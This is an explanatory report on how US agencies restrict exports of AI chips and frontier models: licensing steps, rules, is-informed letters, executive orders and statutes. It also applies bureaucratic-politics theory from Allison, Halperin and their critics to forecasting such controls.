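# Predicting US controls on frontier AI from conflict between government agencies

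## Who can restrict a technology export, and by what steps

Export controls are laws a government uses to decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who abroad may have them. The United States has had them since the 1940s, for weapons and for civilian products with military uses, such as machine tools, satellites and fast computers. Since 2022 officials have applied them to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to AI models for the first time, in a letter to the developer Anthropic. The letter covered frontier models, the most capable of their time. An access restriction is any government limit on who may buy AI chips, hold a model's files or use a model.

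Companies that build on frontier AI models, and governments that depend on them, would like to know which access restrictions are coming. No single office decides this for the US, so a forecaster has to specify which legal procedure would be used, since that determines who has a say. The Secretary of Commerce can sign a letter on his own authority, a licence dispute can go through three committees to the President, and a statute must pass both houses of Congress.

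A forecast has to say which office acts and by what steps, because the same disagreement between departments can end differently under different procedures. Suppose the Defense Department wants to stop a sale and the Commerce Department does not. If the sale needs a licence, Defense can object to the application, appeal, and win if enough other agencies support it. If the sale does not yet need a licence, Defense has no application to object to and has to persuade Commerce or the White House to create the requirement. If instead Commerce wants to stop the sale and Defense does not, Commerce can create the requirement alone, by letter, the same day.

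### The departments and what each one protects

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does most of the work. It writes the export rules, issues licences and investigates violations. Officials can cite its mission to support selling chips abroad, to keep the world on American technology, or to block the sales. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released in July quotes the mission as advancing "U.S. national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives" while promoting American leadership in technology. The same month, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the bureau, described the mission to Congress in more protective terms, as safeguarding "the crown jewels of the American economy" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

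Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CAISI issues no licences and writes no export rules, but Commerce relies on its technical judgement. When a member of Congress pressed Kessler in July 2026 on whether BIS had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, he said that CAISI was responsible for this work (S&P Global, 2026).

Three other departments may review any licence application that comes to Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the regulation that governs licensing, lists what each of them mainly cares about:

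- Defense: items that Commerce controls for national security or regional stability, and encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, is part of this department.
- State: the same two headings, plus missiles, nuclear proliferation, terrorism, crime control and sanctions.
- Energy: nuclear proliferation.

BIS has put its advanced-chip controls under "regional stability", which covers exports that could upset a military balance abroad. Chips are therefore a central concern for Defense and State. Energy has the same right to review chip licences but a much smaller listed interest in them, so it could be the swing vote. The Justice Department has a narrower interest, in encryption and wiretapping equipment, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions.

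Congress gave the President the power to control exports, and the President acts through the departments. Within the White House, the National Security Council, the President's staff for foreign and defence policy, coordinates the departments, and the Office of Management and Budget reviews their more important regulations.

The agency that issues a rule may not be the one that decided it. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access to AI chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A forecaster who had studied only the views of BIS officials would have missed the views of the people who decided the rule.

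### Two lists, and what counts as an export

The State and Commerce departments each keep a list of goods subject to export controls. State keeps the US Munitions List, which covers defence items, and Commerce keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). Munitions List items need a licence for nearly every destination. Whether a dual-use item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

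The department with jurisdiction, or legal authority, over an item has considerable control over its export before any dispute about a particular sale begins. State decides on exports of items on the Munitions List. For items on the Commerce list, Commerce receives the application, chairs every committee that might hear a dispute, and has the initial power to decide. Defense is involved in both cases, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes it as playing "a key role" in evaluating the licences that other departments refer to it.

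Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence authorisation bill. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiry date. Under the Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) title, the Secretary of Commerce keeps the control list, requires licences and bars transfers "in consultation with" the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, which is a weaker requirement than obtaining their consent.

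Congress also listed the Act's purposes without ranking them. Officials may use controls only after full consideration of the effect on the economy, and only as far as necessary. They must also preserve military superiority, carry out foreign policy and keep American firms competitive in global markets. A closing clause allows them to use the authority only to further all these objectives at once. Because the objectives are unranked, each department can cite the statute to support its position.

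Under the Act, an export includes sending an item out of the country in any manner, as well as releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is known as a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats the designs as having gone to the engineer's home country. US citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees do not count as foreign persons. Because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, a control on technology also limits which of their staff can work with it.

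How well this law fits AI depends on what officials try to control.

Chips are the easy case. They are physical goods, they cross borders, and the Commerce list already includes them.

Model files are nearly as easy to restrict. The important ones are the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that weights are the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025 through its AI Diffusion Rule, but neither it nor the next administration enforced the rule. A control on weights would also not cover ordinary users who reach a model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's machines.

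The law is unclear on whether using a hosted model counts as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website when Commerce sent Anthropic a letter based on the opposite theory. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Fable is one of the Anthropic models), an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that Commerce's theory is a stretch because the user types a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or code. Commerce's best reply is that access can slowly become a transfer through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. The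 essay responds that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from compiled software, yet BIS leaves compiled software out of the deemed-export rule.

Rozenshtein suggests another way for Commerce to restrict foreign use of a model. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer explaining how to build a controlled cyberweapon might count as technology. That would support limits on such answers, but would support a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters could not be trusted to stop them.

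In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the bill as a further reason to doubt that BIS already has this power. This is fairly weak evidence, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about existing powers, and one chamber's view does not settle what an older statute means. Still, a restriction on hosted use is easier to challenge in court than a restriction on chips, so forecasters should expect it to be less likely to last.

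In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted some remote access to advanced chips without calling it an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule requires a licence to send the chips to such a data centre, or to keep them there once the renting starts.

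### A licence application

A licence decision can enforce an existing restriction, soften it with conditions or waive it for one buyer, but it cannot create a new one.

The licensing procedure comes from President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). BIS has copied the order's steps into its licensing regulation, and in 2018 Congress expressed the opinion that licensing should stay consistent with them.

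1. BIS registers the application and has 9 days to return it, ask the applicant for more information, decide it alone or refer it to the other departments.
2. Each department has 30 days from the referral to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and the regulation it relies on. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having no objection.
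3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, a working-level group from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, has 14 days to decide.
4. A department that dislikes the decision has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of assistant-secretary rank vote. The committee has 11 days, and the majority wins.
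5. A department on the losing side has another 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which consists of the department heads with the Secretary of Commerce in the chair. The Board also has 11 days and also decides by majority.
6. A department head who loses there has 5 days to write to the President.

Clinton's order allows 90 days for an application to be decided or referred to the President, and the periods above add up to 90 (9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5). The President has no deadline for deciding.

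The Operating Committee does not vote. Its chair, a Commerce official, hears the other departments and can then overrule all of them, and the decision is final if no one appeals within 5 days. Majority voting starts one level higher, among the assistant secretaries. Commerce therefore controls the result unless another department objects strongly enough to appeal, and each appeal needs a more senior signature. An official confirmed by the Senate must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department, such as the Secretary of Defense, must personally sign the next. Few cabinet members would do that over an ordinary shipment of network equipment.

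Congress made an exception in 2018, which is now in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code. The Operating Committee itself may decide by majority vote in cases that concern commercial communication satellites, certain jet-engine parts, or "emerging or foundational technology". If Commerce treats a frontier model as an emerging technology, which is one of the grounds it gave in the Anthropic letter, the other departments may be able to outvote Commerce's own chair on licences for that model. However, the statute uses the word "may" and does not specify who chooses whether the committee decides by vote.

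Clinton's order gave five agencies a vote at the higher levels of review: Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. A vote by all five could not end in a tie. State absorbed the arms control agency in 1999, leaving four voters in ordinary cases, and the order has no rule for a two-two split. If a tie leaves the earlier decision standing, which seems the natural reading, Commerce needs only one ally to defend its chair's ruling, while an objector needs both of the remaining departments.

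A review can also take longer than 90 days, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or agrees to a delay, while officials check the buyer abroad, and while the State Department seeks assurances from a foreign government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says on its *Operating Committee (OC)* page that the committee's chair decides within 14 days "on average", but the regulation sets a fixed limit of 14 days. A denial takes longer still. BIS first sends a notice of intent to deny, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS changes its mind, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. Revocation can be very fast, because BIS may revoke any licence without notice.

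For some technologies, specialists from several departments confer before making their recommendations. The regulation lists four such groups, which cover missiles, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft. State chairs all four. The regulation lists no group for chips or AI models, so State has no committee of its own through which to shape those cases early.

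### A published rule

A rule changes the regulations for everybody. It can add an item to the control list, add a country to a restricted group, or require a licence for a new kind of end use.

Typically BIS drafts the rule and consults State, Defense and Energy. If the White House budget office considers the draft "significant", it has 90 days, which it can extend, to review the text under Executive Order 12866. It circulates the draft to other agencies, including some that the export statute doesn't mention, but the agencies don't vote. A department that objects tries to get the draft changed or held, and if that fails it takes the matter to the National Security Council or the President. An objector can therefore delay a rule for a long time without winning the argument. Delaying a licence is much harder, because an agency that doesn't respond within 30 days is treated as agreeing.

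The Act also requires the President to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before any change to the regulations. The committees can complain, hold hearings and write bills, but they cannot veto the change.

Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule and take public comments before the final version binds anyone. Congress exempted export controls from this requirement, and from the ordinary statute under which companies sue agencies. BIS therefore often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. BIS announced its November 2026 chip rule on the 15th, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that it was on file the next day and in force on the 19th. Comments were due 60 days after publication. A rule can therefore look sudden to outsiders even after months of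 argument inside the government.

Some members of Congress want State, Defense and Energy to have more than a consulting role. A March 2026 House bill would let any of the three put a proposed rule change to the cabinet-level Board for a vote by a set deadline (Congress.wiki, *Interagency Coordination in Export Controls Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill had made no progress after its introduction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) undoes a rule by issuing another rule. It can also suspend a rule, sometimes briefly and repeatedly. BIS published a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies in September 2025 and suspended it that November for a year. Shortly before the year ended, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) added two months, again without asking for comments first. Officials can also stop enforcing a rule before removing it.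 BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule but removed the text from the regulations only in November 2026. For those eighteen months, the rule was still in the regulations but restricted no one, so a forecasting question about whether it was "in effect" would have been ambiguous.

### An is-informed letter

An is-informed letter is a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The name comes from the regulations, which require a licence when BIS has "informed" a company that it needs one. The 2018 Act allows the Secretary to inform persons "individually by specific notice", and the regulations tie this power to particular risks. For example, the rules on military intelligence let BIS require a licence for any item under Commerce's jurisdiction, even one not on the control list, if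 it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to the intelligence services of China, Russia and certain other countries.

Commerce decides that the risk is unacceptable and sends the company a letter naming the item and the recipients it is worried about. Once the company receives the letter, it needs a licence to export that item to those recipients. Commerce does not notify competitors, and the public learns of the letter only if someone discloses it.

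Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that these letters need no formal sign-off from State, Defense or Energy. He said the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. "We don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence, he explained. The statute leaves room for his reading. It requires the Secretary to consult the three departments when setting up a process for informing companies, but has no requirement to clear each letter with them. Kessler's "necessarily" does not rule out consultation, however. Commerce can still ask the other departments for their views, and they or the White House can ask Commerce to send a letter.

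Rozenshtein explains the letters as a way to avoid the delay of public comment. That cannot be the whole reason, because BIS can also skip public comment on its ordinary rules. A letter also avoids consultation on the text, review by the budget office, advance notice to Congress and publicity. His explanation is stronger for emerging technology, because the Act tells the government to identify that technology first, through an interagency process that includes public comment. Commerce may then impose interim controls, including letters, on what the process has identified. A court might have to decide whether Commerce may send a letter about a technology that has not been through the process.

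The other departments regain their say if the company applies for a licence. The regulation sends all licence applications through the same steps, and by its wording that should include applications required by a letter. Some in Congress evidently doubt that this happens. The U.S. Congress' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act*, a House bill that Michael McCaul introduced in April 2026, would put licences arising from letters through the same interagency process as any other. According to Congress.wiki's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), the bill would also end each letter after 60 days unless Commerce published it or turned it into a regulation.

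A company may prefer to negotiate with Commerce, which can narrow or withdraw a letter as easily as it sent it. The law firm HSF Kramer warns its clients that such requirements are volatile and may be reversed in the short term. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, often before broader, public restrictions. A leaked letter about chips is therefore a decent early sign of a rule, but the same may not be true for models, where there is almost no record.

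Members of both parties have complained about the practice. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected at the July hearing that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Letters are likely to stay in use as long as the head of BIS holds that view.

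### An executive order

The President can direct the departments by signing an order. The Justice Department's lawyers normally check a draft for legality and the budget office gathers the agencies' comments, but no department can stop the President from signing.

An executive order cannot create powers that Congress has not granted, but it can tell agencies how to use the powers they have or set up a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. But Kessler told the committee, in remarks that S&P Global reported, that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to hold back a model whose developer does not take part. The tools he meant include is-informed letters,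 so the threat of a letter gives developers a reason to join the voluntary scheme.

The President can impose compulsory restrictions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to block foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury already uses it to stop some cloud services to Russia. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the law probably would not support a ban on foreign use of a model, partly because Congress has forbidden its use against "informational materials". The essay appears to be wrong to treat ordinary export controls as free of this limit, since section 4813(b) of the 2018 Act bars Commerce from controlling items that the emergency law protects, with narrow exceptions.

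An executive order takes effect when the President signs it, though agencies may need months to carry it out, and a later President can revoke it in a day. The licensing ladder was also set by executive order. Congress endorsed it in 2018 as "the sense of Congress", which is not binding, so a President could change the deadlines and voting rules described above without Congress's approval.

### A statute

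Only Congress can give Commerce clear authority over hosted models or permanently take authority away. A bill needs a majority in each house and the President's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. In practice it also needs support from the committees with jurisdiction, and it often has to be attached to the annual defence bill, as the 2018 Act was.

Most bills do not become law. McCaul's bill had not advanced since he introduced it. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House but was still pending five months later. A forecast of a new statute within a year should start with a low probability and increase it mainly when the text appears in a defence bill.

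A statute is the hardest restriction to remove, because only another statute or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional can undo it. Congress can also use a statute to change how the other routes work, as it did when it wrote a special voting rule for satellites.

| Route | Who has a say | Usual time | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence decision | Commerce first; State, Defense and Energy can appeal to a vote, then to the President | 30 days is the goal, 90 the limit before the President, not counting stopped clocks | Appeal, or revocation without notice |
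| Published rule | Commerce, after consulting the three departments; budget office if "significant"; White House | Months of drafting and review, then in force on publication | Another rule, a suspension, or non-enforcement |
| Is-informed letter | Commerce alone, unless it chooses to ask or the White House steps in | Same day | A second letter, or a court |
| Executive order | The President, with advice from the departments | In force on signature; months to carry out | A later order, a statute, or a court |
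| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the President | A year or more; most bills fail | Another statute, or a court |

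## The theory of bureaucratic politics and the view it disputes

The legal routes determine who may object to a control and when, but not what the officials along each route will want or whether their disagreements will change the result much. Political scientists have argued about these questions since the 1960s, mostly over wars and military budgets. The unified-strategy view holds that a government acts like one person, choosing the option that best serves its goals. The rival theory, bureaucratic politics, holds that decisions come out of bargaining among officials whose agencies have different interests.

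A forecaster who takes the unified view will study the threat, the cost of lost chip sales and how a sensible strategist would respond to both, while one who takes the bureaucratic view will study which department is responsible, what its officials fear and who can overrule them.

### Three explanations of one blockade

The political scientist Graham Allison gave the argument its current form in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). A journal printed a version in 1969, and he expanded it into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. He studied the crisis of October 1962, when American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded by blockading the island. Allison explained the blockade three times, each with a different model of government.

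The rational actor model is an explicit version of the unified-strategy view. It assumes that a nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of each option's consequences. To explain an action, the analyst looks for the goal it served best. To predict one, the analyst asks how the advantages and disadvantages of each option have changed, because an option becomes less likely as its disadvantages grow. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Kennedy's advisers considered six options, from doing nothing to invading Cuba. On this model, the US chose a blockade because it showed American determination in waters where the US Navy was far stronger and gave the Soviet leaders time to back down without humiliation.

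The organisational process model replaces the single decision-maker with large organisations that follow routines. Leaders choose among the options that the organisations have ready, and the organisations carry out the choice in their usual way. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force had a plan for attacking Cuba, but it called for about 500 sorties in support of an invasion, although only about 40 missile sites were known. The Air Force also classed the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a small strike would hit them all. Civilian experts found the following week that the missiles were not really mobile, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

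The governmental or bureaucratic politics model, the one that matters most here, focuses on individual officials, each of whom holds a post, sees a different side of the problem and has some power over the result. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted an air strike. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, supported a blockade. The President's brother Robert objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds, and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen joined them. These three were the advisers Kennedy trusted most. Robert Kennedy later said that if six of the fourteen people involved had been President, the world might have blown up.

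Allison illustrated the three models with a chess game shown on a screen, where the observer cannot see who moves the pieces. Most people would assume that one player was following a plan. After several games, an observer might suspect that separate organisations were moving their own pieces by fixed rules, or that several players were bargaining over every move. With bargaining, a rook's move might help to lose a knight, at no gain to its own side, because it left the rook's owner guarding the king.

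Allison did not think that the models excluded one another. The rational actor model describes the outside pressures on a government, and the other two describe the internal processes through which it responds. He also wanted to use the models for forecasting. In the 1950s, analysts who reasoned from Soviet strategic interests had expected Moscow to build large numbers of long-range bombers quickly, and later large numbers of intercontinental missiles. Allison argued that they would have predicted fewer if they had noticed that the air force was weak within the Soviet military and that the army controlled the rockets. He made this argument in hindsight, when it is easy to find an organisational reason why a forecast failed.

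Allison also made a riskier prediction, on a question that was still open. Many analysts in the late 1960s expected the Soviet Union to agree not to deploy defences against ballistic missiles. Allison thought this much less likely, because a powerful Soviet organisation already ran such a programme and would have to dismantle it. He argued that an agreement would be easier to reach, and would last longer, if it did not cut deeply into the power of any major player. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let both countries keep small systems, and the Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow. This is only one case, and the rational actor analysts were right that there would be a deal, but Allison's theory led to a better guess at its terms.

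### Resultants, channels and seats

Allison distinguished three ways bargaining can end. One group may win outright. Officials may make mistakes, so that the outcome results from misunderstanding or delay. Or groups may pull in different directions and produce a *resultant*, a term from mechanics for the combined effect of several forces. A resultant is a policy that no one proposed and perhaps no one wanted. An export rule that bans chips above an odd performance threshold but exempts certain buyers could be a resultant. If so, the exact threshold was not chosen as the best way to carry out a strategy.

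An *action channel* is a regular procedure for taking government action on a type of issue. It determines in advance who the main players are and where each enters the process, and it gives some of them advantages. The routes in the previous section are action channels, so a forecaster should ask which one officials will use before asking what each player wants.

The theory's best-known rule is that where you stand depends on where you sit, which Allison credited to the political scientist Don K. Price. Officials come to share their organisation's goals, partly because they must keep its loyalty and spend their days on its problems. In a dispute about the B-36 bomber, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble with national security, while the Air Force Secretary praised it. The rule also applies to rank. Presidents try to keep their options open, while department heads try to win the President's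 confidence. Lower officials, who write most of the proposals, struggle to get attention.

Allison's original claim was narrower than the slogan. He said that an official's post reliably predicts his stance on large classes of issues, such as budgets and procurement. He added that officials bring "baggage" to their posts, meaning earlier commitments, personal debts and convictions, which many predictions need to take into account. Export controls are a mixed case because they affect departmental powers, as procurement does, but also raise questions about war and China on which officials arrive with firm views.

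In *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), Allison and Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Defense Department, merged the routines and the bargaining into one theory, treating routines as part of the setting in which officials bargain. Halperin's 1974 book turned the theory into something like a manual for insiders, with chapters on the interests of each kind of participant and the rules they follow. The current edition, by Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, is *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*. According to its publisher's summary, a decision that looks like a planned attempt to influence another country may be a "shaky compromise" between rivals in Washington. That is a useful warning for anyone who reads export controls as messages to Beijing.

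Halperin offered some tests of his own at a December 2006 panel, transcribed in Brookings' *Diplomacy and Security* (2006). He said that no Secretary of the Air Force had ever opposed a new manned bomber. Robert Gates, who was about to become Secretary of Defense, had spent his career at the CIA and had spoken against the Pentagon's usual position on who should control intelligence operations. Halperin proposed watching whether Gates would change his mind once he took office. This is a good test because the person stays the same and only the post changes.

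Halperin also made a forecast about war with Iran. He expected the Defense Department to oppose it, since in his view the department is always wary of using force. He expected the Air Force to tell the President that it could win alone, and guessed that President Bush would want history to remember him for confronting Iran. The United States did not attack Iran while Bush was in office. Halperin had named the players and their positions but not how much weight each one had, so almost any outcome would have fit his account. Later researchers built formal bargaining models to supply the weights that a forecast needs.

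Halperin treated reluctance to fight as the typical Defense position. Critics of the theory have treated eagerness to fight as the typical military position, and counted McNamara's caution in 1962 as evidence against the theory. In the theory's terms, the civilian secretary and the uniformed services may have different seats. But if an analyst can decide afterwards what the holder of a seat is supposed to want, no outcome can count against the rule that officials' positions follow from their seats. An analyst of AI controls therefore needs to write down what Commerce, Defense and the intelligence agencies want before looking at how a dispute ended. This is hardest for Commerce, which has a double mission.

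### The President and the people who work for him

Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) made the most lasting objection to the theory. Krasner argues that the President chooses the most important players, so bureaucratic theorists are wrong to treat officials as independent and take their preferences as given. The President appoints the heads of departments, who tend to share his values and owe their position to him, and he can dismiss them. He also decides whose advice he hears. Robert Kennedy's post as Attorney General gave him no claim to a say over Cuba, yet he was one of the most influential people in the discussions.

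Presidents can also overrule their advisers. On 27 October 1962 a missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and Kennedy vetoed his committee's decision to bomb the site. Krasner also listed officials who did not take the position expected of their department. In 1966 and 1967 the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy in Vietnam, while the Secretary of State defended the military. He thought the theory could not explain sharp changes of direction, such as President Nixon's visit to China, because routines produce only small changes. He also thought it gave politicians an excuse, since voters cannot sensibly punish a president for what the bureaucracy did.

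The last point is about responsibility, so it doesn't affect whether the theory predicts well. The others do, but Krasner qualified them in a way that is more useful to a forecaster than the objection itself. He accepted that agencies can set policy when the President is not paying attention. They can also distort policy while carrying it out. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade line in from 800 miles to 500 to give the Soviet leader more time, and there is evidence that the Navy did not do so promptly. If Kennedy could not fully control his ships while spending nearly all his time on the crisis, a president would presumably have less control over a licensing office.

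Most licence disputes never reach the White House, but the chief executive of a chipmaker may raise a sale of advanced chips to China with the President personally. Krasner's argument implies that agency conflict should predict the first kind of decision well and the second kind badly. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) cites a 1975 test by Wilfrid Kohl that supports this implication. Kohl compared several models of how presidents and subordinates relate, and found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the President and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preferences about it.

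Robert Art objected in 1973 that senior officials often agree. As Bendor and Hammond report his argument, everyone at the top accepted the need for force in Korea in 1950 and in the Dominican Republic in 1965, once they saw that nothing else would work. Only one or two main advisers had doubts about Vietnam. If officials share a view of the world, they have little to bargain over, and that view explains the policy. Art added that disagreement among advisers can strengthen a president, since he can choose whichever side he already prefers.

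The reply to Art is that officials who share a goal often disagree about how to reach it. Nearly everyone in Washington wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Some officials conclude that American companies should sell chips to China so that Chinese developers keep depending on American chips, and others conclude that the companies should sell none. Art's argument still limits what the theory can explain. The theory should be poor at predicting whether there will be any controls on China, and better at predicting their terms.

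### Whether the theory is precise enough to be wrong

Bendor and Hammond admired the ambition of *Essence of Decision* but criticized its logic in detail. They called its bargaining model an "analytical kitchen sink" because it includes posts, personalities, working styles, reputations, deadlines and misunderstandings. Nobody can derive a definite prediction from a model with so many parts, and if a prediction does not follow from the model, it is no evidence for the model when it comes true.

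They also asked why a president would bargain with people he can fire, and found two answers in the older literature. An official may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, who can make trouble if the president overrides him, or he may know things the president does not. Both answers apply to export controls. Members of Congress who want tighter chip rules give some protection to the officials who agree with them, and few people in the White House can judge for themselves whether a particular model is dangerous.

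They also distinguish officials who want different things from officials who want the same thing but disagree about how to achieve it. Two departments with different goals will bargain. If they share a goal and disagree about facts, they may try to persuade each other, and evidence may settle the matter. Much of the dispute over AI chips is, at least on the surface, about facts, such as how fast Chinese firms can replace American chips. An observer cannot tell from a heated argument which kind of disagreement it is. One way to find out is to wait for new evidence and see whether anyone changes position.

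The most useful criticism for this report is that the bargaining model contains almost nothing about hierarchy. Bendor and Hammond revived an example from Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 defence budget. Reformers had proposed to end rivalry among the Army, Navy and Air Force by reorganising them into commands for all-out war, limited war and continental defence. Schilling answered that this would only move the quarrels. The Air Force and the Navy would settle within one command their dispute over how to deliver nuclear weapons, while the Air Force's internal dispute between long-range bombers and tactical aircraft would become a fight between two commands. Different people would then hear each dispute and might decide it differently. The same reasoning applies when Congress moves an item from State's list to Commerce's.

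Allison's rational actor has complete information and is never surprised, and Bendor and Hammond thought he had designed it to fail. A unified government that is unsure of its rival's abilities may hesitate, bluff or change course as it learns. Some behaviour that looks like the result of conflict between agencies is what a single rational planner would do under the same uncertainty.

David Welch reviewed two decades of work in *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992). He reasoned that officials' preferences and influence should both follow from their posts if the bargaining model is to be worth using. He found little support for either condition in the cases scholars had studied. This is more damaging than the complaint about loose logic, because it concerns the only part of the theory clear enough to check.

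Defenders of the theory have tried to repair it. Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of the book in 1999, but Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that it left some of the original conceptual problems unresolved. *Bureaucratic Politics and the Shaping of Policies* (2002) repeated the complaint about measurement and tried to address it by combining the theory with a separate method for describing who has power over whom.

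### What researchers found when they tested it

The theory should predict military budgets well, because agencies care about them and presidents rarely decide the details. Edward Rhodes's 1994 paper *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* therefore used Navy budgets for what he called a critical test. The US Navy has three main communities (aviators, submariners and surface ship officers), each with its own kind of vessel to buy. The Chief of Naval Operations, who heads the Navy, comes from one of the three. If officials' positions within the organisation determine what they favour, and the chief has power, the mix of ships should shift towards his own community during his time in office. Rhodes found that it did not, and that knowing the chief's background did little to help predict what the Navy bought.

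That result is serious because the theory failed where it should have done best. However, the test covers only one office. Congress and the Secretary of Defense also shape naval budgets, so a chief who wants more submarines may not be able to get them. The test also looks at the career an official came from, whereas the rule concerns the post he now holds. A Chief of Naval Operations oversees all three communities and has reason to keep peace among them.

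*Riding Waves or Making Waves?* also studies defence spending, from 1981 to 1993, broken down by service and type of weapon. Weapon budgets grew with the variety of programmes a service was running and with the general commitment to defence spending, so both programmes inside the services and priorities set above them seem to have mattered. An analyst who looked only at the total budget would have missed the effect of the programmes.

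More recent work studies what officials know rather than what they want. Robert Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022) analyses thousands of declassified documents that show what advisers told American presidents in Cold War crises. Diplomats mostly described an adversary's politics, such as its resolve, while defence officials mostly described its forces. Political judgements are harder to make with confidence, so a president who heard mainly from diplomats got a less certain picture. Officials can have this effect without bargaining, even when they all want the same thing. In AI policy, a president will hear about different risks depending on whether a model's testers or its sellers provide the information.

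Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) sorts countries' national security systems since the Second World War by whether agencies have regular access to the leader and whether they share information with each other. Leaders whose agencies had both made fewer miscalculations in international crises than leaders whose agencies reported to them separately or were shut out. Leaders sometimes choose the worse arrangements because they fear their own officials. Jost's finding fits Krasner's view that the leader shapes the bureaucracy, and also the view that the bureaucracy then affects the outcome.

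Neither study concerns trade, and crises differ from licensing in pace and in how much of the President's time they take. The 1991 Gulf War shows fairly well how the President and the agencies divide the work. The President had most control over which questions came up and which option was chosen. Bargaining between agencies explains more about how officials drew up the options, how mid-level career staff behaved, and what happened to military budgets after the war. Most export controls look more like these activities than like the President's choices in the war.

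### The unified view in AI forecasting

The best-known forecasts of how governments will treat advanced AI mostly take the unified view, usually without arguing for it. This is natural, since the forecasts were about what the technology would do and needed some simple assumption about how states would respond.

Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), comes closest to the history of export controls. She followed the state, firms and researchers through the development of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. Their interests coincide at some stages of a technology's life and conflict at others. She expected the state to take more interest in AI as its strategic value became clear, and firms and researchers to cooperate or resist depending on what they would lose from control. Her theory concerns conflict between the government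 and people outside it, not between government agencies.

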